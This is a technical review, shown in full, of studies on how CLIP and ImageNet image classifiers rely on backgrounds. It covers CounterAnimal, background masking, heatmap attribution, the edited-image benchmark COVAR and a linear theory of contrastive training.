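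| ImageNet model | Nearest OpenAI CLIP model | Nearest LAION CLIP model |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11: 73.37%, 56.12% | ViT-B/16: 73.08%, 56.56% | ViT-B/16, LAION-2B: 73.18%, 53.18% |
| ViT-B/32: 79.84%, 64.36% | ResNet-50×64: 80.25%, 66.77% | ViT-L/14, LAION-400M: 80.90%, 63.31% |
| ViT-B/16: 84.97%, 74.98% | ViT-L/14: 85.38%, 70.28% | ViT-H/14, LAION-2B: 85.74%, 73.13% |

VGG-11 is an older convolutional network, and ResNet-50×64 is a greatly enlarged ResNet. OpenAI's models match or beat the ImageNet models in the first two rows but trail by 4.7 points in the third, while the LAION models trail by 1 to 3 points in every row. So at equal easy accuracy, the ImageNet models have a modest advantage that doesn't hold in every case, and it is smaller than when encoders of the same size are compared.

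The ImageNet models also had an advantage on this test. The 45 animals are ImageNet classes, so each of these models was trained on roughly 1,300 labelled photographs of each animal, and the 1,000 possible answers are exactly the classes it was trained to distinguish. A CLIP model is given only the class names, some of which are unusual, such as "ice bear". This helps explain why the ImageNet models do so much better even on the easy photographs.

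### The effect of choosing backgrounds by a CLIP model's errors

Photographs were sorted into the hard groups based on a CLIP model's failures. The groups are therefore difficult for that model partly because of how they were chosen, and some of its measured drop could be due to chance.

If a model recognises an animal 60% of the time on any background, and is tested on 150 photographs of it on each of two backgrounds, chance alone would separate the two measured accuracies by about 4.5 points on average, and by more than 5 points in over a third of such cases. The animal would therefore often pass the threshold for inclusion even though the background made no difference. Picking the best and worst of several backgrounds would widen the spurious gap further. But chance differences this small can't account for most of a 30-point average drop, and every animal in the dataset has a drop of at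 least 10 points for the reference model.

The reference model's results do show signs of selection. Its drop of 30.18 points is about 6 points larger than the next highest among the CLIP models, although three others have the same ViT-B/32 encoder. Replacing the single prompt with OpenAI's 80 templates cut the reference model's drop to 23.46 points, almost entirely because it recognised more of the hard photographs (43.22% instead of 36.95%). The same change cut the drop by 3.4 points for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and 4.0 points for the LAION-2B one, so roughly 3 points of the reference model's reduction are specific to it. Wang and colleagues concluded that their procedure had mainly overfitted to the prompt, not to the model. They also sensibly left out ViT-B/32 encoders and LAION-400M when looking for trends in model size and data size.

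Other CLIP models also do worse on the hard groups, which is reassuring but does not remove the problem completely, because they were tested on the same selected photographs. If the hard group for some animal happens to include many awkward poses, all the models will do worse on it, whatever they learned about backgrounds. It would be cleaner to choose the two backgrounds using half of the photographs and measure the drop on the other half.

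### Repeating the procedure with an ImageNet model

To address the concern about selection, Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 as the reference model and called the resulting dataset CounterAnimal-I. If the choice of reference model determines which models' shortcuts a dataset exposes, the ImageNet models should have larger drops than the CLIP models on CounterAnimal-I, and they do. The table gives the drops, with group averages calculated from the paper's figures.

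| Models | Drop on CounterAnimal (CLIP reference) | Drop on CounterAnimal-I (ImageNet reference) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (the CLIP reference) | 30.18 | 19.71 |
| The 27 other CLIP models, average | 16.6 | 15.6 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 (the ImageNet reference) | 15.37 | 27.74 |
| The 14 other ImageNet models, average | 13.9 | 21.5 |

Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the procedure works for either kind of model and that CLIP and ImageNet models learn different spurious features. The results for the ImageNet models support this interpretation. The other 14 ImageNet models lose about 8 points more on backgrounds that were hard for the ResNet-50 than on backgrounds that were hard for the CLIP model, so they evidently share some of the ResNet-50's weaknesses. They all learned from the same 1.28 million photographs, which would explain the overlap.

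By contrast, the CLIP models other than the reference model lose about as much accuracy on backgrounds chosen with an ImageNet model (CounterAnimal-I) as on backgrounds chosen with a CLIP model (CounterAnimal). For OpenAI's ViT-B/16, the drops are 17.10 and 16.52 points, respectively. Even for the ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 models trained on LAION-400M, the same data as the reference model, the drops on the two datasets differ by only half a point.

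This weakens the claim that CounterAnimal captures correlations specific to CLIP. If it did, we would expect its hard groups to be clearly harder for other CLIP models than those of CounterAnimal-I. The evidence better supports the simpler claim that CLIP models lose accuracy when an animal is away from a favourable background, whichever kind of model was used to choose the background. It also suggests that CounterAnimal makes ImageNet models look better than they would on backgrounds chosen to be hard for them, just as the ImageNet variants may have done for CLIP models.

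Testing each kind of model on the backgrounds chosen with the other kind could make the comparison fairer. The ImageNet ViT-B/16 drops by 9.99 points on CounterAnimal, and OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 drops by 17.10 points on CounterAnimal-I. The CLIP model's accuracy again falls further, but the change of background multiplies the two models' errors by nearly the same factor, 1.66 for the ImageNet model and 1.64 for CLIP.

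Wang and colleagues also list the backgrounds for nine animals in both datasets, as evidence that different models produce very different splits. The hard background differs for seven of the nine. For ostriches, it is water in CounterAnimal and rock in CounterAnimal-I. However, the easy background is the same for eight of the nine, including ground for ostriches, grass for bramblings and rock for agamas (a kind of lizard). Changing the reference model therefore often changed the background where an animal was hardest to recognise, but rarely the one where it was easiest. This would make sense if both kinds of training data show animals mainly in their usual habitats.

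### How often the backgrounds appear in LAION

If the habitat explanation is right, easy backgrounds should be common in web data and hard ones rare. To check, Wang and colleagues used Have I Been Trained, a search tool for LAION-5B, the largest of the LAION sets. Among the 100 images that best matched each animal's name, they counted how many showed the easy background and how many showed the hard one. They skipped cartoons, irrelevant or corrupted pictures, pictures with several kinds of animal, and pictures with unclear backgrounds.

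| Animal | Images with the easy background | Images with the hard background |
|---|---|---|
| Whiptail lizard | 58 (earth) | 2 (human) |
| Dung beetle | 52 (earth) | 0 (human) |
| Ostrich | 30 (ground) | 0 (water) |
| Polar bear | 17 (snow) | 1 (grass) |
| Water snake | 34 (water) | 29 (ground) |
| Flamingo | 1 (water) | 0 (sky) |
| Arctic fox | 23 (snow) | 26 (grass) |
| Brambling | 9 (grass) | 17 (sky) |

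The easy background was more frequent for 36 of the 44 animals listed, although the vulture counts are for grass and sky, not the dataset's sky and trees. This is the most direct evidence that the reference model's preferences follow how often animals and backgrounds appear together on the web, and it fits the polar bear example.

The evidence has several weaknesses. Many counts are tiny, like the single flamingo on water, and the exceptions include animals with large drops. The reference model scored 41 points lower on arctic foxes on grass than on snow, though grass was slightly more frequent in the sample. Water snakes have the largest drop in the dataset but appeared on the ground nearly as often as in water, which fits the idea that the word "water" in their name causes the drop. The sample may also be biased, because if the search tool ranks images by their similarity to the name in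 a CLIP-style model, the top 100 will favour pictures that such a model already scores as typical.

A more basic problem is that these counts describe each animal separately, but how strongly a background suggests one animal also depends on how often it appears behind others. Snow also appeared behind 23 of the arctic foxes and 13 of the ptarmigans, so it narrows down the possible animals without identifying one. A proper test of the explanation would compare how often each background appears across classes and check whether the difference predicts the size of the drop.

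### MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA

Chat models that answer questions about pictures often use CLIP to process the images. MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, for example, connect a CLIP-style image encoder to a language model, so they could share CLIP's reliance on background cues. Wang and colleagues tested both on CounterAnimal. Scoring 1,000 names with a language model takes a lot of computation, so they limited the choices for each animal to the 20 names that the reference CLIP model rated most similar to photographs of that animal. They asked each model "What is the main object in the image?", measured how well it predicted the answer "A" followed by each name, and counted the best-predicted name as its choice.

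In the main text, Wang and colleagues compare these results with CLIP figures that are labelled as 20-name results but are identical to the 1,000-name figures. The comparison below uses the true 20-name results from the paper's appendix.

| Model, choosing among 20 names | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna 7B) | 47.99% | 39.73% | 8.26 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 40.06% | 30.09% | 9.97 |
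| OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 | 86.38% | 72.12% | 14.26 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 82.27% | 64.89% | 17.38 |

The mix-up makes little difference, since shortening the list of names changed the CLIP models' accuracies by 2 points or less. The chat models' accuracies drop less on unusual backgrounds, but these models misidentify more than half of the animals even on the easy backgrounds, so they have fewer correct answers to lose. Their smaller drops are therefore poor evidence that adding a language model reduces background reliance.

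The chat models' accuracy also depends heavily on the question. It generally fell when Wang and colleagues asked for a detailed description instead. It fell severely when they asked whether a particular animal was in the image, because the models often said yes when it was not.

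## The view that benchmarks mistake hard photographs for background reliance

The accuracy drop between CounterAnimal's easy and hard groups measures background reliance only if the two groups are equally difficult in every other way. Wildlife photographs often don't meet that condition, as with the dung beetles held in people's hands. Agarwal and colleagues point out that flamingos in the easy and hard groups have different poses. A flamingo on water is usually standing, with its legs and curved neck visible, while one against the sky is usually flying. A model that misses the flying bird may be relying on water, or it may just recognize flamingos in flight poorly.

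Accuracy can also hide background reliance. Agarwal and colleagues show that CLIP correctly names a water ouzel, a small bird that lives along streams, because of the water around it. They also show CLIP mistaking a jaguar for a cheetah based on the animal itself. Only the ouzel seems to involve a background shortcut, yet only the jaguar lowers the accuracy score.

To try to avoid this problem, Rubinstein and colleagues removed the backgrounds from CounterAnimal and measured how much of the drop remained. Agarwal and colleagues instead left the photographs unchanged and traced which part of each one produced the model's answer.

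### Removing the background

Rubinstein and colleagues used the same masking method as on ImageNet-9, which they call OCCAM (Object-Centric Classification with Applied Masks). Their segmentation model, HQES, divides a photograph into regions without naming what is in them. They drop regions that are smaller than a thousandth of the picture, are in more than 30 separate pieces, or cover at least six of eight points around the edge (the corners and the midpoints of the sides), because these are unlikely to be objects. For each remaining region, they paint the rest of the photograph grey, draw the smallest rectangle around the region, extend it to a square and resize the square to the model's input size. This produces several pictures, one of which should show the animal alone. They choose the picture for which CLIP gives the correct label the highest probability and use CLIP's answer for that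 picture as the result.

If backgrounds alone caused the drop in accuracy, removing them should make the model about equally accurate on both groups of photographs. For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, removing them reduced the drop from 15.0 points to 8.5. By this measure, the background accounts for 6.5 points, or 43% of the drop, and the rest comes from something about the animals as photographed. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that backgrounds are a factor but might not be the main one, and that the easy photographs may be 8 to 10 points easier even without their backgrounds.

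Their results on UrbanCars suggest that masking can remove a shortcut. Li and colleagues had pasted the cars into their scenes, so only the surroundings could make a car harder to recognise in one scene than in another. Masking raised the same CLIP model's worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 87.2% to 100%, and it also removed most of the errors in the worst group of Waterbirds. The 8.5 points that remain on CounterAnimal are therefore unlikely to come from a general failure of masking.

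The next table shows how the CounterAnimal drop depends on the details of the method. FT-Dinosaur, an alternative to HQES, divides each image into five regions and outlines objects less precisely. AlphaCLIP is a modified CLIP model that receives the mask as an extra channel alongside red, green and blue. The mask marks where AlphaCLIP should focus, but the background stays in the picture.

| Model and source of the masks | Drop, mask chosen with the correct label | Drop, mask chosen without it |
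|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, no masks | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, FT-Dinosaur | 12.7 | 13.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, HQES | 8.5 | 8.8 |
| AlphaCLIP ViT-L/14, no masks | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| AlphaCLIP ViT-L/14, FT-Dinosaur | 15.3 | 17.2 |
| AlphaCLIP ViT-L/14, HQES | 15.2 | 16.4 |

AlphaCLIP's drop hardly changes, and Rubinstein and colleagues cite this as evidence that the hard photographs are harder for other reasons. This is weaker evidence than the result for ordinary CLIP, because AlphaCLIP still receives the background as input and can still use it. The less precise FT-Dinosaur masks also remove less of ordinary CLIP's drop than the HQES masks do, as we would expect if some of the drop comes from the background.

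Using the correct label to choose the mask could favour the wrong region, such as a patch of water in a photo of a water snake, because the water suggests the right answer. Rubinstein and colleagues checked this on Waterbirds, which has accurate masks of the birds. In a random sample of 100 images, the rule chose something other than the bird in 5. They also tried a rule that replaces the label with a measure of how uncertain five CLIP models are about each picture. With HQES masks, the drop was 8.8 points under this rule and 8.5 under the rule that uses the label, so using the label makes little difference to the drop.

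Cropping is a bigger problem, because it enlarges the animal as well as removing the background. An animal that spans half the width of a photograph becomes twice as wide, so it covers four times as many of the model's patches. If animals are smaller in the hard photographs, as birds in the sky often are, enlargement helps the hard group more, and some of the 6.5 points comes from size. Mistakes in the masks could have the opposite effect. Cutting off thin legs or losing an animal behind branches might lower accuracy most in the hard group, and the 8.5 points that remain would then overstate how much harder those animals are to recognise.

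A general improvement would also shrink the drop in accuracy from easy to hard photographs. Without masks, this model's error rate is about twice as high on the hard photographs as on the easy ones. If masking removed 43% of the errors in both groups, the drop would fall to about 8.6 points while the error ratio stayed the same. Rubinstein and colleagues' results table gives only the drop for ordinary CLIP, but they report both accuracies for AlphaCLIP. HQES masks raised its accuracy from 79.0% to 84.4% on the easy photographs and from 62.0% to 69.2% on the hard ones. The masks removed 26% of the errors on the easy photographs and 19% on the hard ones, so the error ratio rose from 1.81 to 1.97 even though the drop shrank.

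For some models, masking barely changed the drop, which stayed at around 10 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp and around 6 for a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B. No model that Rubinstein and colleagues tested had a drop below 5 points, with or without masks. If the photographs alone cause a drop of about 5 points, a model with a drop of 6 or 7 points on CounterAnimal may have almost no background reliance that the benchmark can detect.

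An independent test with simpler crops gave a similar result. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024), in *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly*, used an object detector to draw a box around the animal and padded the box to a square with a constant colour. Some background remains inside the box. They compared the accuracy of SigLIP2, a recent CLIP-style model, on these crops with its accuracy on the whole photographs and on photographs with the animal blanked out.

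| Input to SigLIP2 | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 95.50% | 89.36% | 6.14 |
| Box around the animal | 94.19% | 88.44% | 5.75 |
| Photograph with the animal blanked out | 84.01% | 75.89% | 8.12 |

Cropping reduced the drop by only 0.4 points and slightly lowered accuracy on both groups. If the hard backgrounds were misleading the model, cropping out most of the background should have helped. Janouskova and colleagues find this result counter-intuitive and partly attribute it to the detector's trouble locating some animals, such as thin spiders, and to problems with how the dataset was put together.

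The last row shows that SigLIP2 still named most of the animals after Janouskova and colleagues had blanked them out. The blank area keeps the animal's outline, so the model could have used its shape as well as the surroundings. Janouskova and colleagues object to calling every such association spurious, since the surroundings can be useful evidence when the object is ambiguous. A model can therefore use the background heavily without losing much accuracy on CounterAnimal.

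### Locating the evidence in each photograph

Agarwal and colleagues wanted to classify individual errors by their source. Their method, Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI), estimates how much each part of an image contributes to its similarity with a text prompt. A ViT-B/16 has a vector for each of an image's 196 patches. CCI sorts these vectors into seven clusters of similar patches, so the animal might form two clusters and the grass another. It then blocks one cluster at a time, so that the model's attention mechanism, which combines information across patches, cannot use the patches in that cluster. The model produces a new image vector without them, and CCI compares it with the text again.

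If $s$ is the original similarity and $s_k$ is the similarity with cluster k blocked, the importance of the cluster is

$$w_k = \frac{s - s_k}{\sum_{j=1}^{7}(s - s_j)}$$

A cluster gets a large weight if removing it lowers the similarity a lot. Colouring each patch by its cluster's weight gives a heatmap of the evidence for that prompt.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the heatmaps by replacing the highest-ranked pixels with noise, about 0.5% of the image at a time, and measuring how quickly CLIP's accuracy fell. Accuracy should fall quickly if a heatmap has found the pixels CLIP relies on, so a smaller area under the accuracy curve is better. On ImageNet, the area was 0.181 for CCI and 0.246 for the next best method. The researchers used seven clusters but got similar results with anything from three to ten.

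To classify an error, they made a heatmap for the class that CLIP wrongly predicted. They used another segmentation model, GroundedSAM, to separate foreground from background, and measured how much the heatmap overlapped with each. If it overlapped mainly with the background, they counted the error as background-driven. For the remaining errors, they asked the chat model GPT-4o whether the predicted and true classes look alike, and if it answered yes, they counted the error as a fine-grained confusion. GroundedSAM's masks agreed closely with existing masks for 12,419 ImageNet images.

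Agarwal and colleagues deliberately included any prominent object in the foreground masks, not just the animal, so that an error caused by a bucket in front of the animal would not count as background-driven. Their figures for background-driven errors therefore cover scenery but not co-occurrence shortcuts.

They applied the method to a CLIP ViT-B/16 on CounterAnimal. The last row of the table is calculated from the two above it.

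| | Easy | Hard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs misclassified | 32.1% | 46.6% | 14.5 points |
| Background-driven share of the errors | 6.23% | 7.26% | 1.0 points |
| Background-driven errors as a share of all photographs | 2.0% | 3.4% | 1.4 points |

Background-driven errors thus explain about 1.4 of the 14.5 points, or roughly a tenth of the drop. This calculation assumes that 6.23% and 7.26% are shares of the errors, not of all photographs. Agarwal and colleagues' other results confirm this. They report fine-grained confusions of 60.4% on CounterAnimal, which can't be a share of all photographs because the model misclassified only 46.6% of even the hard ones. If the percentages did refer to all photographs, the background would explain only about 1.0 point.

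The background-driven share was also lower on CounterAnimal (6.7% for both groups combined) than on ordinary ImageNet photographs (9.1%), which is surprising because CounterAnimal was designed to expose background reliance. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that accuracy is an unreliable way to diagnose background reliance.

### Why a heatmap can miss the background's effect

A background can determine a model's answer without supplying most of the evidence. Suppose a model must decide whether a photograph of a jaguar on open grassland shows a jaguar or a similar-looking cat. The figures below are invented and calculated by adding the contributions of the animal and the grassland.

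| Invented example | Similarity to "cheetah" | Similarity to "jaguar" |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the animal | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Contribution of the grassland | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The model answers "cheetah". The heatmap for "cheetah" puts 80% of the weight on the animal, so Agarwal and colleagues' method would count this as a foreground error, and GPT-4o would presumably call it a fine-grained confusion. But without the grassland, the model would have answered "jaguar", by 0.21 to 0.20. The heatmap explains the image's similarity to "cheetah", while the mistake depends on the difference between its similarities to "cheetah" and "jaguar".

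On CounterAnimal, 60.4% of the errors are confusions between classes that look alike, so the background could have decided many of them. The results do not show how many. One could find out by blocking the background clusters and measuring the change in the gap between the model's scores for the wrong and right classes.

The method could also undercount background reliance. In a Vision Transformer, patches exchange information in every layer, so by the last layer a patch on the animal also carries some information about its surroundings. Agarwal and colleagues describe blocking attention at every layer in their main paper, but in the supplement they write that they block it only at the final one. If they block only the final layer, the method counts any background information already mixed into the animal's patches as coming from the animal.

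The result also depends on the attribution method. On misclassified Waterbirds images, Agarwal and colleagues measured an average background attention of 0.164 with CCI and 0.042 with an older method, TextSpan. They take the higher figure as a sign that CCI is better at detecting background reliance, but a fourfold difference on the same images leaves a lot of uncertainty about the true figure.

Masking and heatmaps therefore measure different things. Rubinstein and colleagues' masks show whether the model does better without the background, which is more relevant to explaining a drop in accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues' heatmaps show where most of the similarity comes from. This could explain why masking attributes 43% of the drop to the background and the heatmaps only about 10%, although the two groups also tested different CLIP models. The 43% may be too high because cropping enlarges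 the animals, and the 10% is probably too low because of the lookalikes. The evidence still supports the critics' main point that much of CounterAnimal's drop does not measure background reliance.

### COVAR

Agarwal and colleagues built the benchmark COVAR (Controlled Variants) from edited images so that they could change one thing at a time. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes, from African elephants and slugs to pretzels and submarines. They then instructed Emu2, an image-editing model, to put each object into 20 new settings, including a railway track, a living room, a desert and a crowded marketplace, and leave the object intact. This gave 33,000 images (33 × 50 × 20).

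They then made 11 altered versions of each image. Four show the object smaller, two show it from a new viewpoint, and the others are flipped horizontally, flipped vertically, rotated, shifted or cropped. Including the 33,000 starting images, the total is 396,000.

Putting the objects on new backgrounds lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 by an average of 23.78 points compared with the original photographs. Accuracy barely changed for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but fell by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels.

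Particular backgrounds also seem to attract particular answers. On railway tracks, CLIP's most frequent predictions were locomotive, bullet train and freight car. Bullet trains and freight cars are not among the 33 classes, so those predictions are all mistakes. The top predictions for some other backgrounds are weaker evidence because they include correct answers. "Arabian camel" was the top prediction in the desert, for example, but Arabian camels are one of the classes and appear in the desert images.

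The next table gives Agarwal and colleagues' results for the same model on six of COVAR's eight sets, all with the new backgrounds. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Change to the image | Accuracy | Background-driven share of errors | Background-driven errors as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| New background only | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5% |
| Flipped horizontally | 52.3% | 13.8% | 6.6% |
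| Rotated | 42.6% | 16.0% | 9.2% |
| Flipped vertically | 35.2% | 14.2% | 9.2% |
| New viewpoint | 26.1% | 16.8% | 12.4% |
| Smaller object | 25.0% | 33.9% | 25.4% |

When the background is supposed to be the only difference from the original photographs, 15.6% of errors are background-driven. That is more than twice the 6.7% on CounterAnimal, but still a small share for such a dataset. The original accuracy on these classes must have been about 76%. If 9.1% of errors on the original photographs were background-driven, as on ImageNet as a whole, such errors rose from about 2.2% of images to 7.5%. That accounts for only about 5 of the 24 points of accuracy that CLIP lost when Agarwal and colleagues changed the backgrounds.

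The other 19 points have two plausible explanations. The heatmaps may miss much of the background's effect, because of lookalikes or because the model has lost a helpful setting. For example, CLIP may confuse a water ouzel in a living room with another small bird, even while focusing entirely on the ouzel, because there is no stream to help identify it. The method would count this as a foreground error even though the change of background caused it. Alternatively, the editing may have changed more than the background.

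### How much of the fall comes from the editing

Agarwal and colleagues asked 41 people to rate how well the edited images preserved the main object, and the average rating was 4.86 out of 5. The edits are therefore unlikely to have badly damaged the objects. But people can overlook small changes to a texture or outline that a model depends on, and the rating doesn't cover whether the lighting and edges look natural. The classes with the largest falls include a lizard and a slug, which a model may have to tell apart from similar species by fine detail.

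COVAR lacks a control in which the same editing tool gives an object a new version of its usual setting. If accuracy also fell sharply there, the editing would be the cause. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) used a similar control on a different set of edited ImageNet pictures. They cut out each object along its bounding box, filled the hole with an image-generation tool, and pasted the object back at one of three sizes, on either its own filled-in background or a random one. Both versions have a pasted rectangle with visible edges, so the difference in accuracy between them mostly reflects the background.

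One of their models, OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B fine-tuned on ImageNet's labels, scored 81.92% on the ordinary ImageNet photographs. The table shows its accuracy with the object pasted in the centre of a 224-pixel-wide image.

| Size of the pasted object | Share of the image | Own background | Random background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 × 112 pixels | 25% | 71.31% | 46.43% | 24.88 |
| 84 × 84 pixels | 14% | 63.65% | 28.56% | 35.09 |
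| 56 × 56 pixels | 6% | 44.78% | 7.15% | 37.63 |

At the largest size, shrinking and pasting the object lowered accuracy by 10.6 points even on its own background, and changing the background lowered it by another 24.9. COVAR's average fall of 23.78 points therefore probably comes from both the editing and the background, with the background contributing more. However, Emu2's edits may do more or less damage than Fatima and colleagues' pasting. Fatima and colleagues' model is also not a zero-shot classifier, and its additional training on ImageNet may have strengthened its reliance on ImageNet's backgrounds.

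### The effect of object size

Fatima and colleagues also found that the background matters more when the object is small. On a random background, the model lost 35% of its correct answers at the largest object size and 84% at the smallest. Position had little effect by comparison. With the largest objects on random backgrounds, the model scored 46.43% with the object in the centre and 47.93% with it in the top right corner.

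COVAR shows the same pattern. To make an object smaller, Agarwal and colleagues placed the image on a canvas up to eight times as large and used another image-generation model, Stable Diffusion, to fill in the surroundings. The background-driven share of ViT-B/16's errors rose from 15.6% to 33.9%. The model also made many more errors overall, so background-driven errors rose from 7.5% to 25.4% of all images, which accounts for about two-thirds of the additional errors. Changing the viewpoint lowered accuracy by almost as much, but the background-driven share of errors hardly changed, which suggests that difficult images do not automatically produce background-driven errors.

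In one example, CLIP recognised an elephant on a railway track when it was large in the image, but called it a freight car when it was small. This is to be expected, because a small object covers few patches and gives the model less detail, while the scenery fills the rest of the image.

Some of the increase may come from how Agarwal and colleagues measure it. They decide whether an error is background-driven by how much the heatmap overlaps with the object and with the rest of the image. If the canvas was eight times as wide, an object that had filled the original would be 28 pixels across, less than two of ViT-B/16's patches. A heatmap made of whole patches, grouped into seven clusters, can hardly match something that small, so it will tend to overlap more with the background regardless of what the model is using. Fatima and colleagues' results avoid this problem because they rely on accuracy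 alone, and they point to the same conclusion.

On CounterAnimal the bias would run in the opposite direction. The animals fill most of the frame, leaving little background for a heatmap to overlap with, and the dataset lacks the distant shots where the background is likely to matter most. The small share of background-driven errors may therefore hold only for animals seen close up, and models could rely much more on the background when classifying distant animals in wildlife camera pictures.

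## Whether matching images to captions teaches context

CLIP's training loss falls when an image becomes more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, whichever part of the image causes the change. Suppose most photographs captioned "polar bear" show snow. Few of the other captions in a batch of 32,768 belong to snowy photographs, so a model that associates snow with the words "polar bear" can rule out most of them without using the bear. The association raises the loss only on exceptions, such as a polar bear on grass or a ski slope without a bear. Doubling the dataset with pairs of the same kind keeps the proportion of exceptions the same, so the association lowers the average loss by as much as before.

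*SAGE* (2025), a paper about choosing prompts, formally defines this problem and calls it "multimodal spurious bias". In its example, the caption "a photo of a landbird" does not mention a land background, but most of the matching images show one. A CLIP model may therefore align the caption with land backgrounds instead of the bird's features.

Dai and Joshi (2024), in *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations*, found signs of such an association. They collected 800 to 1,000 images for each of several categories and compared them with prompts for objects that the images did not contain. "A photo of a camel" matched images of deserts without camels better than images of pastures, and "a photo of a polar bear" matched images of glaciers without bears better than images of bamboo forests. "A photo of a dog" showed no comparable difference between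 forests and deserts. CLIP's vectors evidently encode some context for animals with a distinctive habitat. But a model could place "camel" closer to deserts than to pastures and still tell camels from cows by the animals themselves.

### A model with one object feature and one background feature

Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into a theorem about a much simplified CLIP. Each image-caption pair in their model comes from two numbers, an object feature $z_o$ and a background feature $z_b$. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, say +1 for a polar bear and −1 for a brown bear. The background type $a$ is also +1 or −1, say +1 for snow and −1 for grass. The two features follow normal distributions:

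$$z_o \sim N(y, \sigma_o^2), \qquad z_b \sim N(\mu a, \sigma_b^2), \qquad \Pr(a = y) = p$$

The object feature averages +1 for polar bears and −1 for brown bears, and $\sigma_o^2$ is its variance among bears of the same kind. The background feature averages $+\mu$ on snow and $-\mu$ on grass, with variance $\sigma_b^2$, so $\mu$ is the strength of the background relative to the object. The probability $p$ is the share of training pairs in which the bear has its usual background. In the test data that share is one half, so the background carries no information about the label.

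The image and the caption each encode both numbers, with some random noise. The captions in this model therefore describe the background as well as the object. The encoders are linear, meaning that each multiplies its input by a single matrix of weights, $W_I$ for images and $W_T$ for captions. Wang and colleagues also use a linearised version of CLIP's loss, which has an exact solution:

$$L = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} s_{ij} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_{ii} + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert W_I^{\top} W_T \rVert_F^2$$

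Here $n$ is the number of training pairs and $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$. The first term is the average similarity of mismatched pairs and the second is the average similarity of true pairs. The last term, with a constant $\rho$, penalises large weights. At the minimum, the product $W_I^{\top} W_T$ is proportional to the covariance between images and captions in the training data, which measures how much their features vary together.

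This solution shows how an unmentioned background affects the answer. The prompt for a class contains the average object feature of that class, +1 or −1, and a background of zero. Apart from a constant factor, an image's similarity to the prompt for class $y'$ is

$$s(y') = y'\left[(1 + \sigma_o^2)\, z_o + c\, z_b\right]$$

where $c$ is the covariance between the background in the image and the object in the caption. The model answers "polar bear" when the bracket is positive. Although the prompt has no snow in it, snow raises the score for "polar bear" whenever $c$ is above zero.

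The formula does not include the number of training pairs, which affects only how closely the learned weights match the covariance of the source. A larger sample of the same web data therefore brings the model closer to the same $c$.

### Theorem 1 and a worked example

The theorem covers the case where the background is both strong and nearly always the usual one.

| Symbol | Meaning | Condition | Example |
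|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma_o^2$ | Variance of the object within a class | Constant as n grows | 1 |
| $\sigma_b$ | Standard deviation of the background | Smaller than $\sigma_o$ | 0.5 |
| $\mu$ | Strength of the background (the object's is 1) | At least $(\sigma_o^2 + 2)/2$ | 2 |
| $p$ | Share of pairs with the usual background | Approaches 1 as n grows | Near 1 |
| $n$ | Number of training pairs | Large | Large |

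The image and caption vectors must also have at least on the order of n entries, which makes the model "overparameterised": it has enough weights to fit its training data exactly. Under these conditions, and with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows, Theorem 1 gives two bounds. The error rate on images where the background conflicts with the object is at least $1 - \Phi(\kappa_1)$, and the accuracy on images where they agree is at least $1 - \Phi(\kappa_2)$, apart from terms that vanish as n grows. $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and

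$$\kappa_1 = \frac{\sigma_o^2 + 2 - 2\mu p}{D}, \qquad \kappa_2 = \frac{-2\mu p - \sigma_o^2}{D}, \qquad D = \sqrt{(1 + \sigma_o^2)^2 \sigma_o^2 + (2\mu p - 1)^2 \sigma_b^2}$$

With the example values, D is √(4 + 9 × 0.25) = 2.5. Then $\kappa_1$ is (1 + 2 − 4) / 2.5 = −0.4, and $\kappa_2$ is (−4 − 1) / 2.5 = −2. The model gets at least about 98% of the agreeing images right but at least about 66% of the conflicting ones wrong, which is worse than guessing. For example, it would misclassify most polar bears on grass as brown bears.

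The proof contains a mistake that makes these bounds weaker than they should be. As Wang and colleagues define the model, $c$ equals $\mu(2p - 1)$ and the background of a polar bear on grass averages $-\mu$. The proof uses $2\mu p - 1$ and $-1$ instead, which match only when $\mu$ is 1. With the correct values, the example has an error rate of about 81% on conflicting images and an accuracy of 99.6% on agreeing ones, so the conclusion still holds.

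The theorem's conditions are extreme. The table below shows the same model's accuracy, calculated with the corrected values, when the correlation is weaker or the background is less prominent. The object variance is still 1 and the background's standard deviation is still 0.5. Each cell gives accuracy on agreeing images, then on conflicting ones.

| Training pairs with the usual background | Background strength 1 | Background strength 2 |
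|---|---|---|
| Nearly 100% | 92.7%, 68.6% | 99.6%, 18.6% |
| 90% | 91.5%, 72.2% | 99.2%, 28.9% |
| 75% | 89.3%, 77.2% | 97.4%, 50.0% |
| 60% | 86.4%, 81.6% | 91.8%, 72.5% |
| 50% | 84.1%, 84.1% | 84.1%, 84.1% |

The linear model therefore also supports the argument for varied data. If a broader collection lowers the share of polar bears on snow from 90% to 60%, accuracy on the conflicting images rises from 28.9% to 72.5% even when the background is strong.

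It is hard to say which cell resembles the web. In the small sample from LAION-5B, the share was high for polar bears but only about half for arctic foxes. A world with two animals also exaggerates how much a background reveals. As for strength, Wang and colleagues interpret a large $\mu$ as a background that takes up much of the image, which fits a distant animal better than CounterAnimal's close-ups.

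### Why another theory reaches the opposite conclusion

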